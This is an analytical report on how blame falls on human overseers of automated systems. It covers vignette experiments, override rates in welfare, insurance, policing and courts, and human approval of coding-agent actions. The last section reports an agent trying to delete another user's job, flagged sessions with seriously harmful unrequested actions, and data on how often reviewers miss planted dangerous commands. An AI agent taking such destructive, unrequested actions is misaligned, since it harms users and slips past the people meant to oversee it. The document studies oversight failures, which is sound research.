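Researchers can test Elish's claim about blame with vignettes, short stories about an accident involving a person and a machine. They randomly vary one detail between readers and ask how much they blame each party. If Elish is right, readers should blame an overseer who could do very little, and they should blame the machine or its maker less when there is an overseer.

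### Sharing a car with a machine

*Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes* (Awad, Levine and colleagues, 2020) reports five such experiments with American participants. In the relevant cases, the car had a human driver and a machine driver. One was the main driver, and the second was supposed to watch and step in. In the central story, the main driver heads towards a pedestrian, the second driver does nothing, and the pedestrian dies.

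In Study 1, 786 people rated each driver from 0 to 100 for blame and for causing the death, and the researchers combined the two ratings. A machine that was driving scored 57.2 if its supervisor was human and 68 if its supervisor was another machine, although it behaved identically in both cases. The difference was larger in Study 2, where the machine scored 59.5 with a human supervisor and 75.6 in a fully automated car. Half the participants in Study 2 rated the manufacturer instead of the car, so the result probably applies to companies too. The idea that a human's presence protects the technology had little support from Elish's cases and has much more from these two studies.

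In all five studies, the human also got more blame than the machine in the same car, but the gap varied widely.

| Study | Story | People who judged shared-control cars | Extra points for the human |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Both drivers fail to avoid a pedestrian | 786 online workers | 16.9 |
| 2 | The same | 382 online workers | 17.5 |
| 3 | Both drivers stay on course and kill five people, when swerving would have killed one | 389 online workers | 3.6 |
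| 4 | Both drivers fail to avoid a pedestrian, told as a news report | 375 online workers | 10.7 |
| 5 | The same news report | 2,000 people representative of the US population | 2.6 |

The gap in Study 3 is probably small because the case was a dilemma. Refusing to swerve into one person to save five is not clearly a mistake, and participants blamed both drivers much less than in the other studies. The news format may explain why the gap in Study 4 is smaller than in Studies 1 and 2, but the researchers also asked only about blame and showed each person a single story, so the cause is unclear.

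Study 5 repeated Study 4 with a different sample, and the gap fell by three-quarters. Given the standard errors, chance is an unlikely explanation, and the drop probably reflects who answered. The online workers in Studies 1 and 2 had a median age of about 33, compared with 49 in Study 5. Study 5's representative sample is the better guide to public opinion, and it rated the machine at about 66 and the human less than three points higher. Most demographic groups also rated the human higher, but such a small difference is weak evidence that the public makes scapegoats of drivers. Study 5 also didn't include a car without a human, so it can't show whether the human's presence protected the machine from blame.

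Another reason these experiments are an imperfect test of the moral crumple zone is that the main driver and the second driver received ratings within two points of each other in four of the five studies. People therefore seem to have blamed the human for being human, mostly regardless of whether they were the overseer. Nothing in the story suggests that the human lacked time to swerve, either.

### When the driver could do little

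Beckers, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues (2022) tested a situation closer to nominal control in *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes that they cannot reasonably avoid*. In their story, a car drives itself without trouble for a long time, then meets a situation it doesn't recognise and asks the driver to take over immediately. The driver doesn't, and the car crashes. In one version, the driver had been paying full attention. In the others, the driver had been choosing a podcast or reading the news, or had been daydreaming about dinner or a holiday.

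About 240 people with driving licences each read one version. They understood that a distracted driver was less aware of the road and less able to take over. But they blamed distracted drivers about 10 points more than attentive ones, and their ratings of the driver's ability had no measurable effect on how much responsibility they assigned to the driver. In the statistical model, the car scored about 65 points below the driver, and the manufacturer about 56 points below. Neither the car nor the manufacturer received more blame when the driver was less able to act.

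The ratings don't fully support the paper's title, so this evidence for Elish may be weaker than it looks. The published coefficients imply that participants rated a distracted driver's ability to take over at roughly 40 out of 100 and an attentive driver's at roughly 75, so they thought the driver had a reasonable chance. The argument that the crash was unavoidable relies on research into how badly people monitor automation, which Beckers and colleagues did not describe to participants. More than half the participants had never driven a partially automated car.

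Many participants said that using the car meant accepting the job of supervising it. This argument for indirect blame is fair against a driver who chose to read the news, but it is harder to apply to one whose mind wandered, because people do not usually decide to daydream. Participants blamed both drivers about equally, though Beckers and colleagues doubt that everyone noticed the difference between them.

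People do sometimes consider ability when assigning blame. Leichtmann, Hinterreiter and colleagues (2024) had participants sort pictures of mushrooms as edible or poisonous with the help of an app, then read about a poisoning caused by the app's mistake. How much participants blamed each party depended on how far they thought it was obliged and able to prevent the poisoning. Having just tried the task themselves may have helped them judge what a user could be expected to notice. Few of Beckers's participants had comparable experience.

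Arnestad, Meyers and colleagues (2024), in *The existence of manual mode increases human blame for AI mistakes*, tested how a control that exists only in theory affects blame. Dinerstein (2024), in *The Illusion of Control*, describes one of their experiments, in which 136 Norwegians read about a self-driving car that swerved into traffic and seriously injured two people. Half read that the car could only drive itself. The other half read that it also had a manual mode, but that the owner had chosen the automatic one. Those who read about the manual mode condemned the owner more and held the manufacturer less liable.

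The same thing happened in stories about a surgical robot, an AI that read X-rays and an AI that picked shares. Arnestad and colleagues conclude that a theoretical option to take control increases blame even when people lack the time or ability to use it. A further experiment with 454 Americans suggested two reasons. Readers thought an owner with a manual mode had done more to cause the accident, and they found it easier to imagine the owner preventing it.

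Of the experiments described here, this one supports Elish most directly, because adding a control of little practical use moved some blame from the company to the person. Readers still held the manufacturer or hospital more liable than the human in every story. They may also have been blaming the owner for choosing the automatic mode, although the story described the car as safer than human drivers. In a separate survey, most of 97 Americans preferred a car with a manual mode even if it cost 10% more and the automatic mode drove better, so buyers may pay extra for a feature that later increases their share of the blame.

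People still place some blame on a human who has no controls. *Not in Control, but Liable?* (Zhai, Wang and Liu, 2024) compared occupants of driverless cars with a passenger in an ordinary taxi after the same accident. None of them could affect the driving. Across seven experiments with 2,668 participants, people held the occupants of driverless cars more responsible than the taxi passenger. Participants did not believe these occupants had more control, but expected them to foresee what might happen if they used such a car. Some of the blame that falls on an overseer may therefore come from having used or accepted the technology.

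### A nurse in, on and out of the loop

The conference abstract *In the loop, out of sync* (2026) reports two experiments that test the categories lawyers and philosophers use. In both, a hospital's AI triage system gives a patient too low a priority, and the patient dies. Participants judged the system, the nurse who operated it, the IT staff who designed it and the hospital board that commissioned it.

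The first experiment, with 260 people, varied whether the nurse was in, on or out of the loop. Participants blamed her about equally when the system needed her approval (in the loop) and when she only watched and could intervene (on the loop). They blamed her far less when she was out of the loop, a very large difference by the usual standards of psychology. A hospital that moved its nurses from approving each decision to watching a screen might therefore reduce their influence without reducing the blame they face.

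The second experiment, with 520 people, also varied whether the system satisfied the tracking and tracing conditions for meaningful human control. When it did not, participants blamed the IT staff and the board more, but their rating of the nurse did not change.

That is close to what Elish describes, though the extra blame on the designers and the board is evidence against the idea that the overseer shields them. The effects on the IT staff and the board were fairly small, explaining about 2% and 3% of the variation in ratings. According to the abstract, there were further scenarios, with 3,700 participants in total, which should show whether the pattern extends beyond one hospital and one nurse.

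### The price of disagreeing with the machine

A radiologist has real control because they can examine the scan and overrule the software, but blame can affect whether doctors use that control. Michael Bernstein and colleagues asked more than 1,300 members of the public to act as jurors in a lawsuit against a radiologist who had missed an abnormality. According to Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds*, in a case about bleeding in the brain, the share who sided with the patient depended heavily on what the AI had found.

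| What jurors learned about the AI | Share siding with the patient |
|---|---|
| Nothing, since the case did not mention AI | Just over 56% |
| It also missed the bleeding | 50% |
| It also missed the bleeding, and jurors learned how often its all-clear results are wrong | One-third |
| It found the bleeding | Nearly 75% |

Making the same mistake as the AI helped the radiologist a little, but making a mistake when the AI was right hurt her much more. A radiologist who worries about lawsuits therefore has a reason to accept whatever the software flags, even when she thinks it is mistaken. Jurors will hear about the one time she dismissed a correct warning, but probably not about the hundreds of false alarms she was right to dismiss, because those patients have no reason to sue. This pressure could make her control nominal even if her authority and workload stay the same.

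The team's next experiment, described in Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception*, gave 282 people the same kind of case. In every version, the AI detected the bleeding and the radiologist missed it. Nearly 75% of participants found that she had failed in her duty of care when she had read the scan once, after seeing the AI's warning. The figure was 53% when she had read it both before and after the warning.

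The patient was harmed just as badly in both versions. The researchers did not study why participants reacted differently, but participants may have seen the first reading as evidence that the radiologist had thought for herself. A hospital could adopt double reading for this legal advantage whether or not it catches more bleeding. Grayson Baird, one of the researchers, warned that if radiologists become afraid to disagree with AI, more people will have to undergo unnecessary scans and tests.

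### How responsible overseers feel

Overseers also judge themselves. In *Don't blame me*, Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026) had 274 people supervise a simulated delivery drone through ten emergencies. Each time, participants saw six possible actions and had up to seven seconds to pick one or reject them all. For some participants, an AI system had greyed out the actions it classified as unsafe, leaving four, two or one to choose from. In the final emergency, every available action led to a crash, so that everyone experienced a failure.

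People with only one available action felt less responsible than everyone else. They also felt they had done less to cause the crash and known less about the situation. Going from six actions to two made no detectable difference, so people seem to need a choice to feel responsible, but not a wide one. Those with one action could still refuse it, as an overseer with a yes-or-no button can, but participants across the experiment rejected every available action in fewer than 2% of decisions. Faas and colleagues suggest that refusing did not feel like a real choice because it could not save the drone.

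Participants with only one action did not hold the developer any more responsible than the others did, so the responsibility they no longer felt did not clearly shift to anyone else. If real overseers react the same way, an organisation that reduces their job to approving one recommendation may end up with nobody who feels responsible for the result. But the AI in this experiment was reliable until the final round, and following it produced better decisions than choosing freely. Participants may have felt less responsible because they accurately judged how little they contributed.

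Arnestad's readers put more blame on someone whose control existed only in theory, while the drone overseers with almost no choice felt less responsible. Overseers may therefore be surprised by how harshly others judge them, but no single experiment here compared an overseer's view of herself with an outsider's view of the same nominal role.

Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams*, found what seems to be the opposite. Around 1,800 people in four studies read about a two-member team that processed bank loans and did something wrong, such as rejecting applicants unfairly. Participants weren't told which member was at fault. They held the human 7 to 14 points more responsible when the other member was an AI than when it was a second human, even when they imagined themselves in the job.

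The results probably conflict because participants knew different things about the human's freedom to act. The loan stories didn't say how much freedom the human had, and people assumed it was more than the AI had. In the second study, the belief that the AI had less autonomy than a human colleague explained the effect. The drone overseers could see that they had almost no freedom to act. All four loan studies used the same kind of workplace and none was preregistered, so the size of the effect elsewhere is uncertain.

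### Why the results disagree

Other researchers find no special tendency to blame humans. Meier, Wylie and Laham (2025), in *Who's to Blame?*, gave 628 people stories about driving, medicine and military decisions in which a human and a machine each acted independently. Participants blamed whichever had broken a norm, regardless of whether it was the human or the machine. The more they blamed one, the less they blamed the other.

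Awad's experiments show the same pattern. In a second story, the main driver is safely on course and the second driver wrongly swerves into a pedestrian. Participants in Study 1 rated the driver who swerved about 64 points higher for blame than the main driver, and whether the driver who swerved was human made no reliable difference. The same participants blamed the human more when both drivers had failed. People may therefore blame whoever violated the norm when only one party did, and tend to blame the human more when both did or when they can't tell.

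This also explains how an overseer can be blamed even if people care only about norms. The human in Meier's stories was not responsible for supervising the machine, so its mistake was not also hers, but an overseer has a duty to catch mistakes, and every one she misses looks like a breach of that duty. An organisation that gives someone a duty she cannot perform creates a norm she is bound to violate. Readers who then blame her are consistent, but they have not asked whether the duty was reasonable.

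People also care about who chose the harmful act. In the first study in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, 2026), a user asks an AI to make money and the AI decides to hack bank accounts. Participants gave the AI a blame score of 78 and the user 45. In a later study, the user ordered the hacking, and participants gave the user 87 and the AI 47. An overseer differs from both users because she neither sets the goal nor chooses the means. But the results suggest that people will blame an AI agent heavily if they believe it made the decision itself.

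When Carro and Lagnado swapped the roles, so that the human did what the AI had done, participants consistently judged the human to have contributed more to the harm than an AI in the same position. When they added the AI's developer to the story, participants thought the user had contributed less, but their view of the AI did not change. Experiments that mention only a driver and a car may therefore exaggerate how much people would blame the driver after a real accident, when lawyers and journalists would also discuss the manufacturer.

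In *Responsibility Gaps and Retributive Dispositions* (Kneer and Christen, 2023), 307 people in the United States, Japan and Germany read a version of Sparrow's story about an aircraft that bombs surrendering soldiers. The pilot was either a man or an autonomous system, and a general had sent the aircraft on a different mission. On average, participants held the autonomous pilot morally responsible, though less so than the human pilot. Sparrow had expected people to resist holding an autonomous system responsible.

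Kneer and Christen's claim that people partly excuse humans who work with autonomous systems has support from only one comparison, in which the general who sent the robot received less blame than a human pilot who dropped the bomb. But the general received more blame for sending a robot than for sending a human. Total responsibility for the general and pilot together did not differ significantly. Replacing the pilot with a machine therefore moved some blame up to the nearest remaining human, as Elish would predict. The general had the authority to decide whether to use the machine, though, so the blame was less obviously unfair.

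Longin, Bahrami and Deroy (2023) found in *Intelligence brings responsibility* that people can think of an AI assistant as a tool and still assign it part of the responsibility. Assistants that played an active role received more credit for good outcomes than blame for bad ones. This fits Medsker and Virmani's complaint that machines get credit for reliability that depends partly on human work.

### From vignettes to juries

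Awad and colleagues predicted that juries would be too lenient towards carmakers when both the driver and the car had failed, and argued that federal safety rules might therefore be needed. They pointed out that before the 1960s American manufacturers had largely escaped liability for injuries to a car's occupants because people attributed crashes to drivers, and that regulation changed this. They also argued that public reactions to early Tesla and Uber crashes matched their findings. But two well-known accidents don't test the findings well, and a 2.6-point gap in the representative sample is a weak basis for predicting verdicts.

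A rating from 0 to 100 is also very different from a verdict. A jury decides a legal question about particular defendants and may never be asked about anyone who hasn't been sued or charged. Jurors discuss the case after hearing witnesses and a judge's instructions. Discussion could correct or strengthen a first impression, and none of these experiments tested which. Real accidents also come with photographs, grieving families and years of press coverage.

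Bernstein's experiments are closer to a trial because participants had to say whether the radiologist was liable or had met her duty of care, though they still decided alone after reading a short summary. The most useful lesson for real trials may be that one fact easily changed their answers. When participants learned the AI's error rate, the share siding with the patient fell from half to a third, and a good defence lawyer would make sure that jurors heard that rate. An overseer's lawyer could similarly explain how quickly attention fades during monitoring, or how many seconds she had for each case. Beckers and colleagues leave open whether such information would change whom people blame. The French appeal court that convicted Airbus and Air France had heard this kind of evidence about the pilots, but its members were judges and had far longer to consider the case than any participant in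 these experiments.

Most malpractice claims settle before trial, according to Penn State. Mock-jury results can therefore matter even if they don't predict verdicts, because a hospital that expects to lose may settle earlier or change how its radiologists work. Verdicts in cases about crashes involving automated cars provide a separate test of whom juries blame.

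## Override rates and review times in deployed decision systems

An office that uses an automated system on real cases usually does not know which outputs are wrong, unlike researchers who plant errors in an experiment. Its records may show how many outputs the reviewers changed and how long the reviews took, and outsiders have to infer from this whether anyone was really checking.

### What a low override rate can mean

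Polish job centres used their profiling system on every unemployed person in the country, according to *What Makes an Ideal Unemployed Person?*. A clerk interviewed each person using a computer, which then assigned the person to one of three categories. The clerk could change the result, but Jędrzej Niklas, Karolina Sztandar-Sztanderska and Katarzyna Szymielewicz reported in 2015 that clerks did so in 0.58% of cases.

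About a third of people ended up in the third category, which qualified them for little help. The rules made it difficult to change a person's category, according to HIIG, a Berlin institute for internet research. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska found in *Changing social citizenship through information technology* that profiling shut many unemployed people out of job programmes and deprived them of a right of appeal. This left the clerk as the main safeguard against a wrong profile.

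An override rate of 0.58% looks like rubber-stamping, but it could also mean that the system was nearly always right. If e is the system's error rate, h the hit rate and f the false override rate, then:

override rate = e·h + (1 − e)·f

The override rate alone is not enough to work out three unknown numbers. In each row of this table, clerks change 58 out of 10,000 profiles. The numbers are hypothetical and are based on the assumption that changing a wrong profile corrects it.

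| Wrong profiles before review | What the clerks do | Wrong profiles after review |
|---|---|---|
| 58 | Find every wrong profile and change nothing else | 0 |
| 1,000 | Find 5.8% of the wrong profiles and change nothing else | 942 |
| 1,000 | Change profiles at random | About 1,046 |
| 3,000 | Find 1.9% of the wrong profiles and change nothing else | 2,942 |

The best way to tell these offices apart is to have an expert reassess a random sample of cases without seeing the system's output. The sample has to include cases the clerks didn't change, because those contain the missed errors. It also helps to know whether the clerks opened the file, whether their changes were concentrated on cases the system got wrong, and what happened to staff who disagreed with the system.

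In Poland, heavy workloads and managers who prohibited overrides suggest that many clerks were passive, but they don't show how many profiles were wrong. The official count could also miss some disagreement, since a clerk who disliked a likely result could have recorded a different answer during the interview.

Fundacja Panoptykon, a Polish digital rights group that studied statistics from 100 job centres, called for a right to appeal. In 2018 Poland's Constitutional Tribunal ruled that the government should have set out the profiling rules in a statute instead of a ministerial regulation, so legal responsibility fell on the state rather than the clerks. The government abandoned the system the following year.

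### Cigna's hundred hours

The review times at Cigna are more informative than an override rate would be. At 1.2 seconds each, 300,000 denials would have taken the doctors about 100 hours in total. According to ProPublica, one medical director denied 121,000 claims in the first two months of 2022, which is about 40 hours' work at the average speed. Two others denied more than 80,000 and 63,000. A former Cigna doctor said it took ten seconds to submit 50 denials. Even if the matching rules were excellent, doctors working at that speed weren't checking how well the rules fitted each patient.

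These figures come from an internal spreadsheet listing how many cases each doctor handled. Former Cigna doctors said all of those cases were denials. The spreadsheet does not show whether, or how often, doctors disagreed with the system.

Cigna sent its medical directors a monthly scorecard showing how fast they had cleared these cases. ProPublica did not report that the company punished anyone for opening files, but a doctor who opened them would have looked slow. An ordinary review could also easily have cost more than it saved. Former executives said that a denial reviewed by a nurse and a doctor could cost a few hundred dollars to process. In 2014, Cigna considered adding a test for nerve damage to the system and estimated that this would produce 17,800 more denials a year and save $2.4 million, or about $135 per denial.

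Cigna expected only 5% of patients to appeal, so few were likely to expose mistakes. Cigna told ProPublica that the process took place after treatment and so did not deny anyone care, but a patient may still have to pay the bill.

Patients sued Cigna in California in 2023. In its answer to the suit, Cigna (2025) denied that its PxDx process was an "algorithm", but admitted using it to determine whether some services were medically necessary. According to Courthouse News' *Judge advances case over Cigna use of algorithms to deny health claims* (2025), the judge allowed claims of unfair competition and breach of fiduciary duty to proceed because Cigna required a doctor to evaluate the need for care. He dismissed all claims by three of the six named plaintiffs.

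By August 2026 two named plaintiffs remained. The parties' *Joint Stipulation and Proposed Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026) describes depositions shared with a similar case in Connecticut and nearly 2.1 million pages of documents from Cigna. The California court had scheduled a trial for November 2027. The suit names Cigna companies as defendants but none of the doctors, who have still had some of the bad publicity because ProPublica had published several of their names.

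### UnitedHealth and the predicted length of stay

UnitedHealth's subsidiary naviHealth manages nursing-facility stays for patients on Medicare Advantage plans, the privately run version of the US health insurance programme for older people. Its software, nH Predict, uses data on similar patients to estimate how long a patient will need to stay. Patients and their families sued UnitedHealth in 2023, alleging that it used the software in place of doctors to deny coverage.

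UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026) states that about 2,000 care coordinators, such as nurses and physical therapists, may approve coverage but not deny it. If a coordinator cannot establish that care is medically necessary, the company says, one of about 122 doctors reviews the case, and only these doctors may deny coverage. UnitedHealth says that the doctors do not rely on nH Predict, and that coordinators use it to plan for a patient's discharge and to help set the dates for reviewing whether coverage should continue.

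A coordinator who thinks the predicted stay is too short can formally approve more days, but Ross and Herman, two reporters at the medical news site STAT, found that this was harder in practice. *Denied by AI*, the Online Journalism Awards' summary of their investigation, says that naviHealth set an overall target of keeping stays within 1% of the predicted days, and that employees who did not follow the predictions closely could lose their jobs.

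*Refusal of Recovery* (2024), a report by the majority staff of the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, describes a patient with a predicted stay of 16.6 days. According to the patient's lawyer, naviHealth denied further coverage on day 17. One percent of the predicted stay is about four hours. An overall target still lets individual stays vary, and one patient proves little. But if STAT's account is right, coordinators had a strong reason not to use the authority that UnitedHealth describes.

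The Senate staff also found that UnitedHealthcare, the group's insurance arm, denied 8.7% of requests for care after a hospital stay in 2019 and 22.7% in 2022. For nursing facilities, the denial rate rose from 1.4% to 12.6%. The company was automating parts of its review during this time. One tool, which pointed reviewers to relevant evidence, cut review time by six to ten minutes per request. In early tests, another model led to faster reviews and more denials. According to the company's minutes, the extra denials came from finding evidence that the first review had missed.

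The denial rate does not show whether that explanation is correct or reviewers had become too willing to follow the software. The Senate staff also did not establish that software caused the overall increase, and considered the figures troubling whether predictive technology or human discretion produced them.

The plaintiffs' original complaint alleged that nH Predict had an error rate of 90%, citing the reversal of more than 90% of appealed denials. This treats the reversal rate among appealed denials as the error rate among all denials. Patients are more likely to appeal when they have a strong case, and a reversal may depend on documents submitted after the denial.

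The US health department's inspector general examined how 19 insurers handled requests for admission to nursing facilities in June 2024 (HHS OIG, *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials*, 2026). The insurers denied 12% of the requests. Patients or their doctors appealed 18% of the denials, and the insurers reversed 95% of those they appealed.

Of every 100 denials, 18 were appealed and about 17 were reversed. Insurers should therefore have reversed between 17% of all denials, if every unappealed denial was right, and 99%, if every one was wrong. An audit of the 82 unappealed denials could narrow this range. The inspector general concluded that insurers had initially refused some patients necessary care, and expressed concern about the denials that nobody had appealed.

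naviHealth processed half of the requests. It denied 14% of them, compared with 11% for insurers that handled requests themselves and 9% for other contractors. Insurers reversed 97% of the naviHealth denials that patients appealed. But these figures do not measure nH Predict, because UnitedHealth says that coordinators stopped using it for admission requests in May 2023. Human review can evidently go badly wrong without it.

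In July 2026, two members of the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations (2026) told UnitedHealthcare in a letter that it had reversed 99.7% of appealed nursing-facility denials. They asked what the company had done to keep predictive software from unduly influencing clinicians.

The lawsuit may provide better evidence. The court has allowed two contract claims to proceed, both of which depend on whether UnitedHealth kept a promise that clinical staff and doctors would make the decisions. The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order* (2026) required the company to hand over records on the evaluation, pay and discipline of care coordinators and medical directors, which could confirm or refute STAT's account of the penalties. The judge did not decide whether nH Predict had made coverage decisions. The case was still pending in August 2026, when the plaintiffs objected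 in *Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion for Leave* (2026) to UnitedHealth's attempt to add a new defence more than a year after the deadline.

### Spanish police and VioGén

Spanish police use the VioGén system to estimate the risk that a victim of domestic violence will be attacked again. An officer fills in a questionnaire, and the software assigns a risk level that guides how much protection the victim receives. Officers may raise the level but not lower it. The Eticas Foundation, which audits algorithms, reported in 2022 that officers kept the software's level in 95% of cases.

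*The New York Times* reported in 2024 that 247 women had been killed by a current or former partner since 2007 after a VioGén assessment, out of about 814,000 reported victims. It also cited a judicial review of 98 killings, in which the software had rated 55 of the women at negligible or low risk. Most victims receive one of these two ratings, so many killings would occur in this group even if the ratings were informative. Killings are so rare that officers would have had to raise the risk level for a very large number of women to protect most of those who died. These figures therefore don't prove that officers should have intervened more often.

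Comparing the cases that officers changed with those they left alone would be a better test, but raising the risk level brings more protection, which may prevent an attack and make a correct override look unnecessary. Researchers would need to compare women in similar danger who received different levels of protection.

Spain's National Court has held the state responsible in at least one case. In 2020 it ordered the Interior Ministry to pay €180,000 to the family of a woman whose husband killed her in 2016, after police had found no appreciable risk. The payment came from the ministry, not from the officers who had assessed her.

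### Call screeners who rejected wrong scores

The best evidence that overseers can catch errors on the job comes from a software fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. When someone reports suspected child abuse or neglect, a call screener decides whether the county should investigate. Since 2016, screeners have seen a score from 1 to 20, based on the county's records, that predicts the risk to the child. The highest scores lead to an investigation unless a supervisor approves an exception.

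For a time, the software calculated some of its inputs incorrectly and displayed wrong scores. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), by Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova, reconstructs the correct scores and compares them with the screeners' decisions. Screeners were less likely to follow the recommendation when the displayed score was wrong, even when departing from it required a supervisor's approval.

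The fault amounted to an accidental experiment with experienced staff and real families. It also made it possible to tell wrong outputs from right ones, which the Polish figure does not. The screeners had a good chance of noticing the wrong outputs because they could hear the caller's account and look at the family's records themselves, advantages that Cigna's doctors did not have.

The study is strong evidence against the idea that people always defer to a score, but it does not show that screeners caught most of the errors. It also measured error against the score the software would have calculated without the fault, and even a correctly calculated score can poorly predict what will happen to a child.

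Overrides in Allegheny also reduced a racial disparity. Hao-Fei Cheng, Logan Stapleton and colleagues examined four years of decisions in *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (2022). The gap between the shares of Black and white children investigated was 9 percentage points with the screeners' decisions, and would have been 20 points if the county had followed the score alone. In interviews, screeners said they considered the whole situation and made allowances for the software's limits. County officials called the comparison hypothetical because they had never intended the software to decide alone.

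The Associated Press reported in 2023 that the US Justice Department was examining whether the tool discriminated against people with disabilities. The department was scrutinizing the county's use of the tool, not the conduct of individual screeners.

### Judges who override often

Frequent overrides do not guarantee good oversight either. A 2011 Kentucky law required judges to consider a risk score when setting bail, and recommended release without a cash payment for defendants at low or moderate risk. Judges could depart from this recommendation if they gave a reason. Megan Stevenson found in *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (2018) that the law increased releases only slightly, and that the increase faded as judges returned to their old habits.

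Alex Albright found in *If You Give a Judge a Risk Score* (2019) that Kentucky judges were more likely to override the recommendation for Black defendants at moderate risk than for similar white defendants. The judges had real control, and their overrides increased a racial disparity. In Allegheny, overrides reduced disparity, so discretion can make a system fairer or less fair depending on who exercises it and what they know.

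Virginia gave judges a risk score to help them decide which nonviolent offenders could avoid prison. Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac found in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* that judges often departed from the recommendations, partly because they had aims other than preventing reoffending. For example, they were lenient towards young defendants, whom the software tended to rate as risky. A judge who thinks a 19-year-old deserves another chance may understand the score and still reject it. This is an error only if the sole purpose of a sentence is to prevent crime. Stevenson and Doleac found no evidence that the scores reduced imprisonment or reoffending, and racial disparities grew in the courts that seemed to use them most.

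Victoria Angelova, Will Dobbie and Crystal Yang came closer to measuring the quality of overrides in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (2023), a study of bail decisions. They could observe whether released defendants missed court or committed another offence, but not what detained defendants would have done. To get around this, they compared judges who received similar cases but released defendants at different rates. They estimated that 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and that most of those judges' overrides were no better than random. The other 10% beat the algorithm on both accuracy and fairness. These judges seemed to make better use of information the algorithm lacked and to react less strongly to dramatic events.

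*Does AI Help Humans Make Better Decisions?*, by Eli Ben-Michael, James Greiner and colleagues, reported a randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, in which showing a judge an algorithm's recommendations did not make decisions about cash bail more accurate. The study also found that following the algorithm alone would have produced worse decisions than leaving them to the judge.

Judges also have unusual protection when they disagree with a system. US judges are generally immune from lawsuits over their rulings, and no manager sets them a target for agreeing with the score. They may still fear publicity if someone they release commits a serious crime, whereas a defendant they detain unnecessarily cannot prove he would have behaved well.

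## Human approval of AI agents' actions

A person overseeing an AI agent may make dozens or hundreds of decisions a day, each about a single step in a longer task, whereas a bail judge reviews one recommendation about one defendant. Much of the published data on how people handle these decisions comes from Claude Code, a programming agent sold by the AI company Anthropic. The user describes a task in ordinary language, and the agent carries it out by editing files and running commands on a computer.

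### What a permission prompt shows

The language model inside the agent proposes an action, and the surrounding program compares it with a list of rules. Actions that can't change anything, such as searching files, run without approval. Before the agent writes a file or runs a command, the program pauses and shows the user the proposed action. The user can approve it, reject it, or tell the program not to prompt again. Claude Code worked this way by default until August 2026, when Anthropic began replacing most prompts with an automated check called auto mode.

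A user who is asked to approve an agent's command is in the loop in the strict sense, with clear authority, a working control and no fixed time limit, but she may not understand the command's effects. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a case, adapted from the company's incident log, in which a user asked an agent to "cancel my job". The agent searched a shared computing cluster, picked the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it, although it might have belonged to someone else. A prompt to approve that deletion would have looked like what the user had requested. To catch the mistake, she would have had to look up whose job it was.

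Longer tasks produce more approval prompts, because each prompt covers a single action. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* acknowledges that under the old default, users could not start a large task and walk away. Agents can also delegate parts of a task to other agents, which take their own actions. The second agent receives the first agent's instruction where a user's request would normally appear, so a step the first agent came up with can look like one a person requested. A reviewer who sees only the second agent's work may be unable to tell who requested the step.

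### How often users approve, and what they miss

Users approve 97% of these prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). An earlier post reported 93%. Like the override rate in Polish job centres, the approval rate can't show whether users check the commands, since most of them are probably harmless. Users reject 39% of the plans that the agent presents before starting work, but they may reject a sound plan because they prefer another approach, which is less likely with a routine command.

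Many users have also reduced the number of prompts they get. By June 2026, about half the users of the command-line version had written a rule approving some commands in advance. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off.

To measure the hit rate directly, Anthropic paid for an experiment with 1,053 professional testers. They worked on coding tasks in a test environment, and partway through each session the researchers replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not on what. Only 143 of them, or 13.6%, rejected the command. Auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. The published totals imply this breakdown:

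| | Auto mode blocked it | Auto mode allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester rejected it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

The testers rejected about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Most of the experiments on automation bias did not vary caseload, so this is unusual evidence of how it affects an overseer. Fatigue is a likely explanation, but testers who click quickly also reach 50 prompts sooner, and they may have been careless from the start.

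Real users might catch more dangerous commands than the testers, who had no code of their own to lose. They might also catch fewer, because few dangerous commands are as obvious as the planted ones. Anthropic did not report how often the testers rejected harmless commands (their false override rate). The company also has a commercial interest in the result, since an agent that needs less supervision is more useful to its customers. But even if real users caught dangerous commands at three times the testers' rate of 13.6%, they would still miss most of them.

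Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Of those with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. This comparison is weaker evidence than the experiment because users chose their own mode and may have used manual approval for riskier work, and because an AI model graded the harm.

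### Approving less and interrupting more

Experienced users approve fewer steps but stop the agent more often. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that people with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any manual approval in roughly 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, this had risen to more than 40%. Users also interrupted a larger share of turns, which are the stretches of work between a user's instruction and the agent's next stop. That share rose from 5% to about 9% over a similar range of experience.

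Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy, from approving each action to watching and intervening when something goes wrong. In this report's terms, these users have moved from in the loop to on the loop. That could improve oversight, because someone who would have clicked through 200 prompts loses little by giving them up and may use the time to look at what the agent is producing. Among Anthropic's staff, interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session between August and December 2025, while the agent's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled.

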